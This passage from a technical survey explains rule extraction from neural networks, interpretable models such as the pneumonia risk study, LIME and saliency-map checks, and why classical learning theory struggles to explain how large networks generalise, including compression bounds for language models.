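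Their MofN method extracts rules from the trained network by sorting the links into each unit into groups of similar weight and giving every link in a group the group's average. It then discards groups that can't affect the result, readjusts the thresholds and writes out what remains. In one of their examples, a unit has three links with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If the threshold is 11, one strong link and all four weak ones fall short at 10.5, while two strong links are enough at 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect the result, and the unit's rule is "at least two of these three".

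For promoters, the method reduced about 3,000 links to nine rules, which Towell and Shavlik admit are "somewhat murky". The nine rules' accuracy on new sequences was statistically indistinguishable from the network's. They also contained a biological finding: the network had learned to ignore the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix. A method that revised the written rules directly had also dropped the helix rules.

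M-of-N rules suit promoter recognition particularly well because an enzyme can bond with DNA at several sites and needs only a certain number of them. Good results on promoters therefore don't guarantee good results elsewhere. The method also depended on the units keeping roughly their original meanings during training, because the extracted rules reused the units' original names. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable, but the hidden units of an ordinary network have no names to reuse.

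### Fidelity

Extracted rules can be accurate without describing the network, so researchers also measure their fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer. On a second DNA problem, finding the boundaries where cells cut out unneeded sequence, the MofN rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed on 95% of the examples the network got right, but only 31% of those it got wrong. The rules therefore usually couldn't explain the network's mistakes, because they gave a different answer on most of those examples.

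On this problem the rules even did slightly better than the network on new examples. Towell and Shavlik argue that this happened because discarding the weak links removed accidental details the network had picked up in training. This helps if the aim is a good classifier, but it also means the rules behave differently from the network they are supposed to explain.

Rule sets that match a network more closely tend to be longer. Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with an exhaustive method that searches for every combination of links strong enough to activate a unit. The exhaustive method needed 322 rules for the promoter network, and its rules agreed with the network 87% of the time, compared with 99% for MofN. To print a readable example, they had to cut the exhaustive set to about three dozen rules, which got about a quarter of the training examples wrong.

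Craven and Shavlik took a different approach with TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries the network without using its weights, and builds a decision tree from the outputs. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads to another test or to a final classification.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's own answers. It looks for the test that best separates them, and makes up extra examples for the network to classify whenever it needs more data. It then extends the tree wherever there is most to gain, according to

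score = share of examples reaching this point × (1 − fidelity at this point).

A branch that receives 40% of the examples and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of the examples and agrees with the network on 50% of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.

Craven's thesis reports tests of an improved version on several problems, including diagnosing heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients. C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ build trees directly from the data, without a network.

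| Model | Accuracy on new patients | Agreement with the network | Average number of tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.5% | – | – |
| TREPAN tree | 83.2% | 96.0% | 10.7 |
| ID2-of-3+ tree | 76.2% | – | 13.0 |
| C4.5 tree | 74.6% | – | 15.5 |

The TREPAN tree was almost as accurate as the network and clearly more accurate than the trees built directly from the data. The ordinary methods had therefore missed a better readable model of similar size.

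The thesis prints a typical tree for this problem. Its first test classifies patients as free of heart disease if they have at least four of ten findings. Most of the findings are unsurprising, such as a normal exercise test or no chest pain during exercise, but the list also includes *high* fasting blood sugar, which few doctors would consider a good sign. The tree is useful because a reader can spot this at once, but the reader can't tell whether the network used blood sugar in this way or TREPAN introduced it while approximating the network. Fidelity doesn't settle the question, because it measures only whether the two models' answers agree, and they can agree for different reasons.

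A tree with few tests can also be hard to read. The thesis shows a tree with just two tests for recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins. One test is whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA "word". Larger trees were more faithful for some problems, such as heart disease, but for promoters fidelity stayed at about 89% as the trees grew.

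The made-up examples could also reduce fidelity. When TREPAN described a group of networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, its fidelity was 89.3%, but this rose above 95% when Craven ran it without made-up examples. Many measurements on a telephone line depend on one another, and TREPAN had filled them in almost independently, so it was describing how the networks classified lines that could not exist.

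All these networks were tiny by later standards. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for M-of-N rules in deep networks, one layer at a time. The search often found short, accurate rules for the final layer, but for the inner layers it often found none that were both simple enough and accurate enough. This suggests that rule extraction may not work as a general way to explain such networks.

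### The pneumonia study

The model that rated asthma patients as lower risk came from a large American project of the 1990s on the cost of health care. It was meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records from 78 hospitals covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability.

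The main measure was each model's error rate, meaning the percentage of deaths among the patients it picked out as likely survivors. When the models picked out between 10% and 60% of patients, their error rates were all within 1% of each other. When they picked out about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died, which is fewer than 20 people in the test group.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues retold the story eighteen years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original study, and in this account the neural networks were the most accurate models, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On one pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the dataset of 14,199 patients the network's lead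 was only about 0.02. The accuracy the project gave up by rejecting the network therefore depends on the dataset, and it was very little by Cooper and colleagues' measure.

The rule learner was less accurate, but people could read what it had learned. On one of the datasets it produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x). More patients with asthma had survived because they were treated aggressively, usually by being admitted straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek medical help sooner.

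According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers inferred from the rule and the shared data that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They could have tested this by giving the network pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in whether they had asthma. They also had ways to repair the fault, such as removing the asthma patients from the training data or deleting asthma from the inputs (although a network might partly recover it from other inputs, such as wheezing).

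But they only knew to look for asthma because they had seen the pattern in another model. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example of a pattern that could have stayed hidden. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have recommended sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could find the asthma weight and change it from negative to positive.

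By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a model that was both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

These curves can take any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. The version in the study also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, out of 1,035 possible pairs. A doctor could look at each of the model's 56 terms as a graph or a coloured map. The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. If the old network did lead logistic regression by 0.02, the additive model roughly matched the network.

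The asthma graph again showed lower risk, and an expert could redraw it. Two other graphs showed a lower risk of death for patients with a history of chest pain and for those with chronic lung disease, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. Caruana notes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody in the 1990s had noticed that pattern. He believes the network had learned it. The decision not to trust the network therefore looks better in hindsight than it could have from the evidence available at the time.

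The graphs show patterns but don't explain them. The heart-rate graph was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database recorded every normal heart rate as zero, so the training data had no values in that range. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the flat stretch for a discovery about pneumonia. Someone who knows the hospital and its records still has to decide which curves to keep.

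### Explaining one decision at a time

Additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, and a single pixel doesn't. When deep networks became the main method for image recognition in the 2010s, many researchers stopped trying to describe the whole model and tried to explain individual outputs instead.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced LIME, which works with any classifier. To explain why a network labelled a picture "wolf", LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with some of the patches greyed out. It runs the network on each copy, and then looks for a simple weighted sum of the patches that reproduces the network's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

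Σ (closeness of copy) × (network's output − *g*'s output)²,

along with a penalty for using many patches. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three still did after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

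Two different rules can produce the same list of weights. Fitting the best weighted sum to the alarm unit's outputs for all eight on-off combinations of its three signals, counted equally, gives weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The other rule from the first section, "A or (B and C)", gives the same weights. Yet the alarm unit never gives an alert without A, while under the other rule A is enough by itself. LIME also shares TREPAN's difficulty with invented examples, because a photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the network's training data.

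Saliency maps use the network's gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used backpropagation to calculate how the score for a label would change if each pixel, rather than each weight, changed slightly. The map shows the pixels with the largest effects as bright spots, and takes only one backward pass to compute. These maps were often noisy, so other researchers developed variants. One, guided backpropagation, discards negative signals on the way back through the network and produces much sharper pictures.

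Sharper saliency maps turned out not to be better explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the higher layers were random, and still showed a clear outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network.

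They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the labels had no real connection to the pictures. Some maps still traced the shape of the object, and a person could easily have taken this as evidence that the network was using the object to choose its label.

A map can pass the test by changing with the weights and still misrepresent them. Binder and colleagues (2023) argued that even a good map should change only partly, because strong signals from the untouched lower layers continue to influence the output after the upper layers are randomised. Small differences between methods are therefore hard to interpret, but the argument is a weaker defence of a map that hardly changes at all.

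### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation matched the original model completely, she argued, we could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. TREPAN's 96% fidelity means that for about one heart patient in 25, the tree gives a different answer from the network.

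Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful, like age or a laboratory result. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use. Rudin's general explanation was that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and when there are very many, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

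The heart-disease results support her on this point, because an accurate small tree existed. But they also suggest a use for black boxes that her argument leaves out. The methods that worked directly from the data missed that tree, while TREPAN found it by querying a network. A hospital could train the network, extract the tree, check it, then use only the tree. Algorithms for building small, accurate models directly have improved a great deal since 1996, so going through a network may be less useful now.

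Critics of Rudin usually reply that her examples are tables of meaningful facts, and that readable models cannot compete on images and language. She accepted that images were harder and pointed to a network from her own group, described in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). It identified birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so it could justify an answer by showing, for example, that the bird's head resembled one in a training picture. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks, but it still measured resemblance with hidden units that nobody had interpreted. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that JPEG compression could lead it to match parts that look nothing alike to a person.

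For tables, the evidence since then has mostly favoured Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the best earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, roughly the size of the pneumonia study. A hospital that insists on a readable model may therefore have to give up some accuracy again, though perhaps too little to affect many patients.

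Attempts to make language models readable resemble the bird network. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a language model with a layer of named concepts that its final decision has to go through. When the model classifies a review as negative, a user can see that "poor service" contributed, and can switch that concept off. On several text-classification tasks, it was about as accurate as an ordinary model. Its last step is as readable as a MYCIN rule, but a large network with unreadable weights still determines whether a review is about poor service.

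## How learning theory expected large networks to fail, and the experiments of 2016 to 2019

Statistical learning theory concerns why a network that fits its training examples should also do well on new ones. The classical explanation is that a learner with few solutions to choose from is unlikely to find one that fits by luck, so a good fit is evidence that it will do well on new examples. A modern network's weights have an enormous number of possible settings, so this argument gives no reason to trust a good fit.

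### Counting the possible networks

Start with a single network whose weights somebody fixed before collecting any data. It gets each example either right or wrong, so measuring its error rate on *n* independent examples is like running an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often such a poll misleads:

probability that the measured error is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

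For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, this comes to less than 0.1%. Test sets work so well because developers choose the network before they look at the test examples.

Training error is less trustworthy, because training chooses the network *after* seeing the examples. If one person tosses ten heads in a row, that is remarkable, but in a crowd of 10,000 somebody almost certainly will. Let H be the set of networks that training could produce, and |H| the number of networks in it. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most |H| times the chance for a single network. Setting |H| × 2e^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the simplest generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

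generalisation gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is useful for small problems. The alarm from the first section has eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and ln 256 is about 5.5. With 500 recorded incidents and δ = 0.05, the cap is √((5.5 + 3.7)/1,000), or just under 0.1. If a rule fits all 500 incidents, we can be 95% confident that it will get fewer than one in ten new ones wrong.

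A network with one million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write down, so |H| is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. If the network is trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, dividing ln|H| by twice the number of images gives 222, and the square root is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a cap of 15 rules nothing out.

For the cap to fall to 0.1 with the same images, ln|H| would have to be about 996. A network of that kind could be described in about 1,440 bits, enough for 45 weights at full precision. Keeping the million weights would require about 1.1 billion images.

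A vacuous bound is still true, but it only leaves open the possibility that the network has learned nothing beyond its training examples. It doesn't predict that the network will fail. Many people nevertheless took the theory as advice to keep models small relative to their data, or to constrain large ones in other ways.

### Finer ways to measure a class

Counting networks is crude because many different weights compute the same function. Suppose a smoke detector goes off when its reading exceeds some cutoff. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, so the formula above gives an infinite cap. But no cutoff can set off the detector for the lower of two readings and not for the higher, so on any given set of readings there are far fewer possible patterns of alerts than cutoffs.

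The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, captures this. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a class can label in every possible way. The smoke detector can label one reading either way but not two readings in all four ways, so its VC dimension is 1. This refinement helps much less for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the bounds need about as many training examples as weights before they fall below 1. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a first layer of 72 units is enough to make the bounds vacuous.

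Rademacher complexity takes the actual training inputs into account. Give each training example a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the network in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of tosses:

complexity = average over random labels of the best achievable (share of labels matched − share missed).

A single fixed network scores about 0, because it matches about half of the coin tosses. A class that can always match 60% of them scores 0.2, and a class that can match any labels at all scores 1. The bound on the gap grows with the score and becomes useless when the score is near 1.

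In 1998 Peter Bartlett showed that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. A network with small weights changes its output only gradually as the input changes. If it also classifies the training examples by a wide margin, with outputs far from the dividing line between categories, its boundary can't twist tightly around each example. Bartlett's bound depended on the size of the weights and the number of layers but did not increase with the number of units, so a large network could count as simple if training kept its weights small.

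This fitted existing practice, since developers commonly used regularisation, which adjusts training to favour simpler or more robust solutions. One form, weight decay, penalises large weights. Other forms are dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped ones. By the mid-2010s, the two natural explanations of why large networks generalised were that something about their architecture kept them simple or that regularisation did.

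### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations in 2016. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten categories chosen at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The new labels had no connection to the pictures, so there was no pattern to learn. If the networks were simple in the classical sense, they should have failed to fit these labels.

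The table gives their results. The two networks with "layer" in their names are plain networks in which every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. Inception and AlexNet here are smaller versions of the well-known image networks with those names.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisation | Test accuracy, true labels, without | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
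|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, the networks still reached zero training error and started to fit sooner than with real pictures and random labels, probably because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

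They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks always fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels, a network memorised thousands of wrong answers and still learned some of the real pattern. Researchers began studying this combination in its own right in 2018.

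The result also held on ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for them. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

A short construction shows why the number of weights makes this possible. Suppose a weighted sum first reduces each image *x* to a single number *s*, different for each training image. Each hidden unit *j* then outputs *s* − *b*ⱼ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. These units, called ReLUs, are standard in modern networks. Take three images with *s* equal to 1, 2 and 3, and three units with *b* equal to 0, 1 and 2. We want the network to output 1, 0 and 1 for the three images, in that order.

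- Only the first unit is active for the first image, and it outputs 1. Give it a weight of 1.
- For the second image the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. A weight of −2 on the second unit brings the total to 0.
- For the third image the units output 3, 2 and 1. The first two contribute 3 − 4 = −1, so a weight of 2 on the third brings the total to 1.

Each new unit corrects the output for one more image without changing the outputs for the earlier ones, so the method works for any labels. It needs 2*n* + *d* weights for *n* images of *d* numbers each, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10. All the networks in the table have more than ten times as many. The construction doesn't show that gradient descent can find such weights, so the experiments were necessary.

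### What the random labels rule out

Without regularisation, Inception had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure were identical. No quantity that is the same in both cases can explain why the gap is so much smaller with true labels. In the updated version of their paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general test for proposed explanations.

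The VC dimension fails the test because it depends only on the architecture. Rademacher complexity also depends on the pictures, but not on their true labels, and it is close to 1 for a class that can fit random labels. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case. It fails too, because it is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

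Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment also counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only simple networks, a much smaller class than the set of all possible weights. If that were so, the theory would guarantee a small gap between the training error and the error on new pictures, for random labels as well as true ones. Since the error on new pictures must be high when the labels are random, the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

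The evidence about regularisation is less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, turning it off lowered test accuracy by about three points for Inception and five for AlexNet. On ImageNet, accuracy fell 18 points, from 77.8% to 59.8%, a large loss for anyone using the network. But 59.8% is still about 600 times better than guessing, so regularisation can't be the main reason the network generalises. It also didn't reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

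Architecture made a bigger difference than regularisation. On CIFAR-10, an unregularised Inception network beat a regularised network with three hidden layers by more than 30 points, even though it had slightly fewer weights. This is consistent with the random-label result, because an architecture can favour solutions that suit photographs even if it can also fit noise.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the true labels or on the weights that training found. A network trained on true labels might have smaller weights or wider margins than one trained on random labels, and a bound could use this difference. Gradient descent might also tend to find solutions that happen to suit real data. Zhang and colleagues gave one early reason to doubt that small weights are enough to explain generalisation. They fitted a kernel method, which amounts to a linear model on transformed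 inputs, to MNIST with and without preprocessing the images. With preprocessing, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%. However, preprocessing changes what the weights multiply, so the two sizes are not strictly comparable.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Theorists responded with bounds based on the trained weights. Two prominent examples from 2017 and 2018 have roughly this form:

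gap ≤ constant × (how much the layers can stretch an input × how far the weights moved in training) / (margin × √n).

Such formulas pass the random-label test in principle, because fitting random labels tends to require larger weights. But an explanation should also hold when the amount of data changes.

Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), checked this by training networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers, *n*, of MNIST digits. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training examples by a fixed margin. The test error fell as *n*^−0.43, so doubling the data reduced it by about a quarter. The bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68, so doubling the data increased them by at least 60%. Networks trained on more data had moved further from their starting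 weights and stretched their inputs more, and this growth outweighed the division by √*n* in the bounds.

These runs updated the weights after every example. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the wrong trend isn't universal. Still, the older bounds based on counting weights at least fall as the data grow. Theorists introduced a new dependence on the amount of data when they replaced the count with the size of the trained weights.

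### A classifier that memorises noise and still works

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to a method that almost all these bounds share. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every network in a class at the same time. Written out, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

|true error − training error| ≤ ε for all networks in H.

The finite-class bound is an example, because multiplying by |H| covers every network at once. Theorists can tighten such bounds by removing from H the networks that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter asked what happens if H is as small as possible, containing only the networks that training produces on typical data.

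Their first example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal dimensions and a very large number, *D*, of noise dimensions. The signal part is an arrow of length 2/√n that points one way for label +1 and the opposite way for label −1. The noise part is random, unrelated to the label, and has a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step, after which the weights equal the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

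In the signal dimensions, the *n* arrows now all point the same way and add up to a length of 2√n. For any example with label +1, the signal therefore contributes 2√n × 2/√n = 4 to the output. In the noise dimensions, the weights are a sum of random arrows, one from each training example. A new example's noise is unrelated to these arrows, so it contributes little, typically about 32 × √(n/D). With 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 noise dimensions, this is about 1.

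A training example behaves differently because its own noise is part of the weights. Multiplying that noise by itself gives its squared length, about 32. Reversing the noise in the example, while leaving its signal and label unchanged, changes the contribution to −32.

| Input with label +1 | Signal | Noise | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | yes |
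| New example | 4 | usually between −2 and 2 | about 4 | almost always |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | no |

The classifier misclassifies a new example only if the noise contribution falls below −4, which happens about three times in 100,000. It misclassifies every example in the reversed training set.

The reversed set defeats uniform convergence because the noise is symmetrical, so that set is just as likely as the original to be drawn as training data. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of unusual training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier in H, so it cannot exclude the reversed set for this classifier alone. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on a typical dataset. This makes ε almost 1, even though every classifier left in H is nearly perfect on new examples.

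The classifier generalises because the signal adds up across examples and the noise doesn't. A uniform bound can't use this fact, because it has to hold even for pairs of classifiers and datasets that never occur together in training, such as a classifier trained on one dataset and the reversed version of that dataset.

### Two spheres

The linear example is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points by which sphere they came from. As they increased the number of training points, n, from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

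They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and gave it the label of that sphere. The new points have the same distribution as the old ones, since both are spread evenly over the spheres. The network classified 0% of the new points correctly, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

Pictures of the network's boundary suggest why. The boundary usually runs between the two spheres near a randomly chosen new point, as it should, but near a training point it bulges outwards or inwards so far that the matching point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. The bulges take up so little space that a new point almost never lands in one, but the constructed points all do. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities that depend on the training set.

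The result shows only that uniform convergence fails in some settings. Nagarajan and Kolter allow that it might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The proof also assumes a two-sided bound. On the reversed set, the measured error is far above the true error, whereas a generalisation guarantee needs to rule out a true error far above the training error. The argument therefore might not apply to a purely one-sided bound. However, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the usual tools are hard to make one-sided, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists normally state in a one-sided form, become nearly vacuous in these examples.

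### PAC-Bayes bounds

Both papers drew replies that offered bounds with useful numbers. Such bounds can be used to certify that a particular network will do well on new data, though a test set already does that, usually much more tightly. They can also be used to explain why networks generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a bound meant for this second purpose should be below 1 and apply to the network as trained, without modification. It should also change as the real gap does when the network's width or depth, the proportion of random labels or the amount of training data increases. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all these conditions.

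Dziugaite and Roy had already obtained a non-vacuous number in 2017, for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single one. Call this distribution *Q*, and let *P* be another distribution that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. In a simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

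average true error under *Q* ≤ average training error under *Q* + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) / (2(*n* − 1)) ).

KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* is from *P* and replaces ln|H|. The divergence is huge if every weight must have one exact value, because *Q* must then be very narrow, but it is much smaller if many weights can vary without harm, because *Q* can then be broad. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of about 3,000 makes the square root 0.16. The corresponding quantity in the CIFAR-10 calculation above was 22 million.

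Dziugaite and Roy started with a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, then used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, adjusting each weight's average and how much it could vary at random. On a two-category version of MNIST, they obtained error bounds of between 16% and 22%, depending on the network. On held-out data, the actual error was at most about 3%.

The bound applies to a network that draws fresh random weights from *Q* for every prediction, not to the original network, and it is a weaker guarantee than a test set provides. It still helps explain generalisation, because it shows that the solution lies in a large region of weights that work nearly as well, and that such a region is enough to guarantee some generalisation. But Dziugaite and Roy accept that their bound can't account for how *well* the network generalises, and they leave open whether gradient descent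 usually finds such regions.

### Compression bounds for language models

Another approach replaces ln|H| with roughly *C* × ln 2, where *C* is the number of bits a network compresses to under a method fixed in advance. A network with a million weights would get the cap of 0.1 calculated above if it compressed to about 1,440 bits. A network that memorises random labels has to store them, so it can't compress this well.

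In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues applied this to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They trained the model from scratch by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers, which a fixed formula converts into changes to the weights. Such bounds give a maximum for how often the model's first guess is wrong, with 95% or similar confidence. Here the maximum was 96.41%, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time.

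This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but it applied to a poor model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. The compressed model's loss on held-out documents was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. For the ordinary model, the bound on error was 100%, which is vacuous. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on the error rate of first guesses became vacuous. The bound therefore depends on real structure in the text, as an explanation of generalisation should.

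A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gave much better bounds for models people used. It counted each token as an example, rather than each document as the earlier bound had, and the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at two bits per weight, the upper bound on the rate of wrong first guesses was 47.5% with 7 billion weights and 58.3% with 70 billion.

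The larger model predicts better but has the weaker guarantee, and the finite-class formula shows roughly why. Seven billion weights at two bits each take up 14 billion bits, and with 1.2 trillion tokens the formula's square-root term is about 0.06. For 70 billion weights, it is about 0.20. That increase of 0.14 outweighs the larger model's lower error on the data.

The guarantee also covers only the passages in the dataset. It limits the error if the *next* token in those passages were drawn again from the same source, but it doesn't cover new passages, which are what users type. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that many passages have several plausible continuations, so a model can't do well on this measure by memorising the continuations it saw. They also found that an approximation of the measure closely tracked the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

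Neither result explains why larger models do better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models whose developers balance size against the amount of training text to get the best result from a fixed computing budget. These models have about one weight for every 20 tokens, whatever their size, so the number of weights per token doesn't explain the improvement. Two other terms in the paper's bound shrink as models grow, because larger models have losses that vary less from token to token, and storing their weights in fewer bits reduces their accuracy less.

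For a typical model, they estimate that the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound allows the loss on new tokens to be almost double that, but it is still informative because random guessing would give about 11. The bound comes closer to an explanation than the earlier ones because it connects the benefit of scale to measurable properties of the models. However, it still treats the compressibility of trained networks largely as an observed fact, and doesn't explain why gradient descent should find compressible solutions.

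### Pointwise bounds

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every trained network its own measure of complexity instead of one value for a whole class. Their theory covers fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the bound is

gap ≤ √( (1/*n*) × sum over layers of (units in the layer and the one before × effective dimension of the layer's input) ).

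The effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary meaningfully. A layer of 4,096 units could use 4,096 directions, but in the widest network that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, several of the later layers used fewer than 20. Most weights in such a layer respond to directions that hardly occur in the data, so they add little to the complexity.

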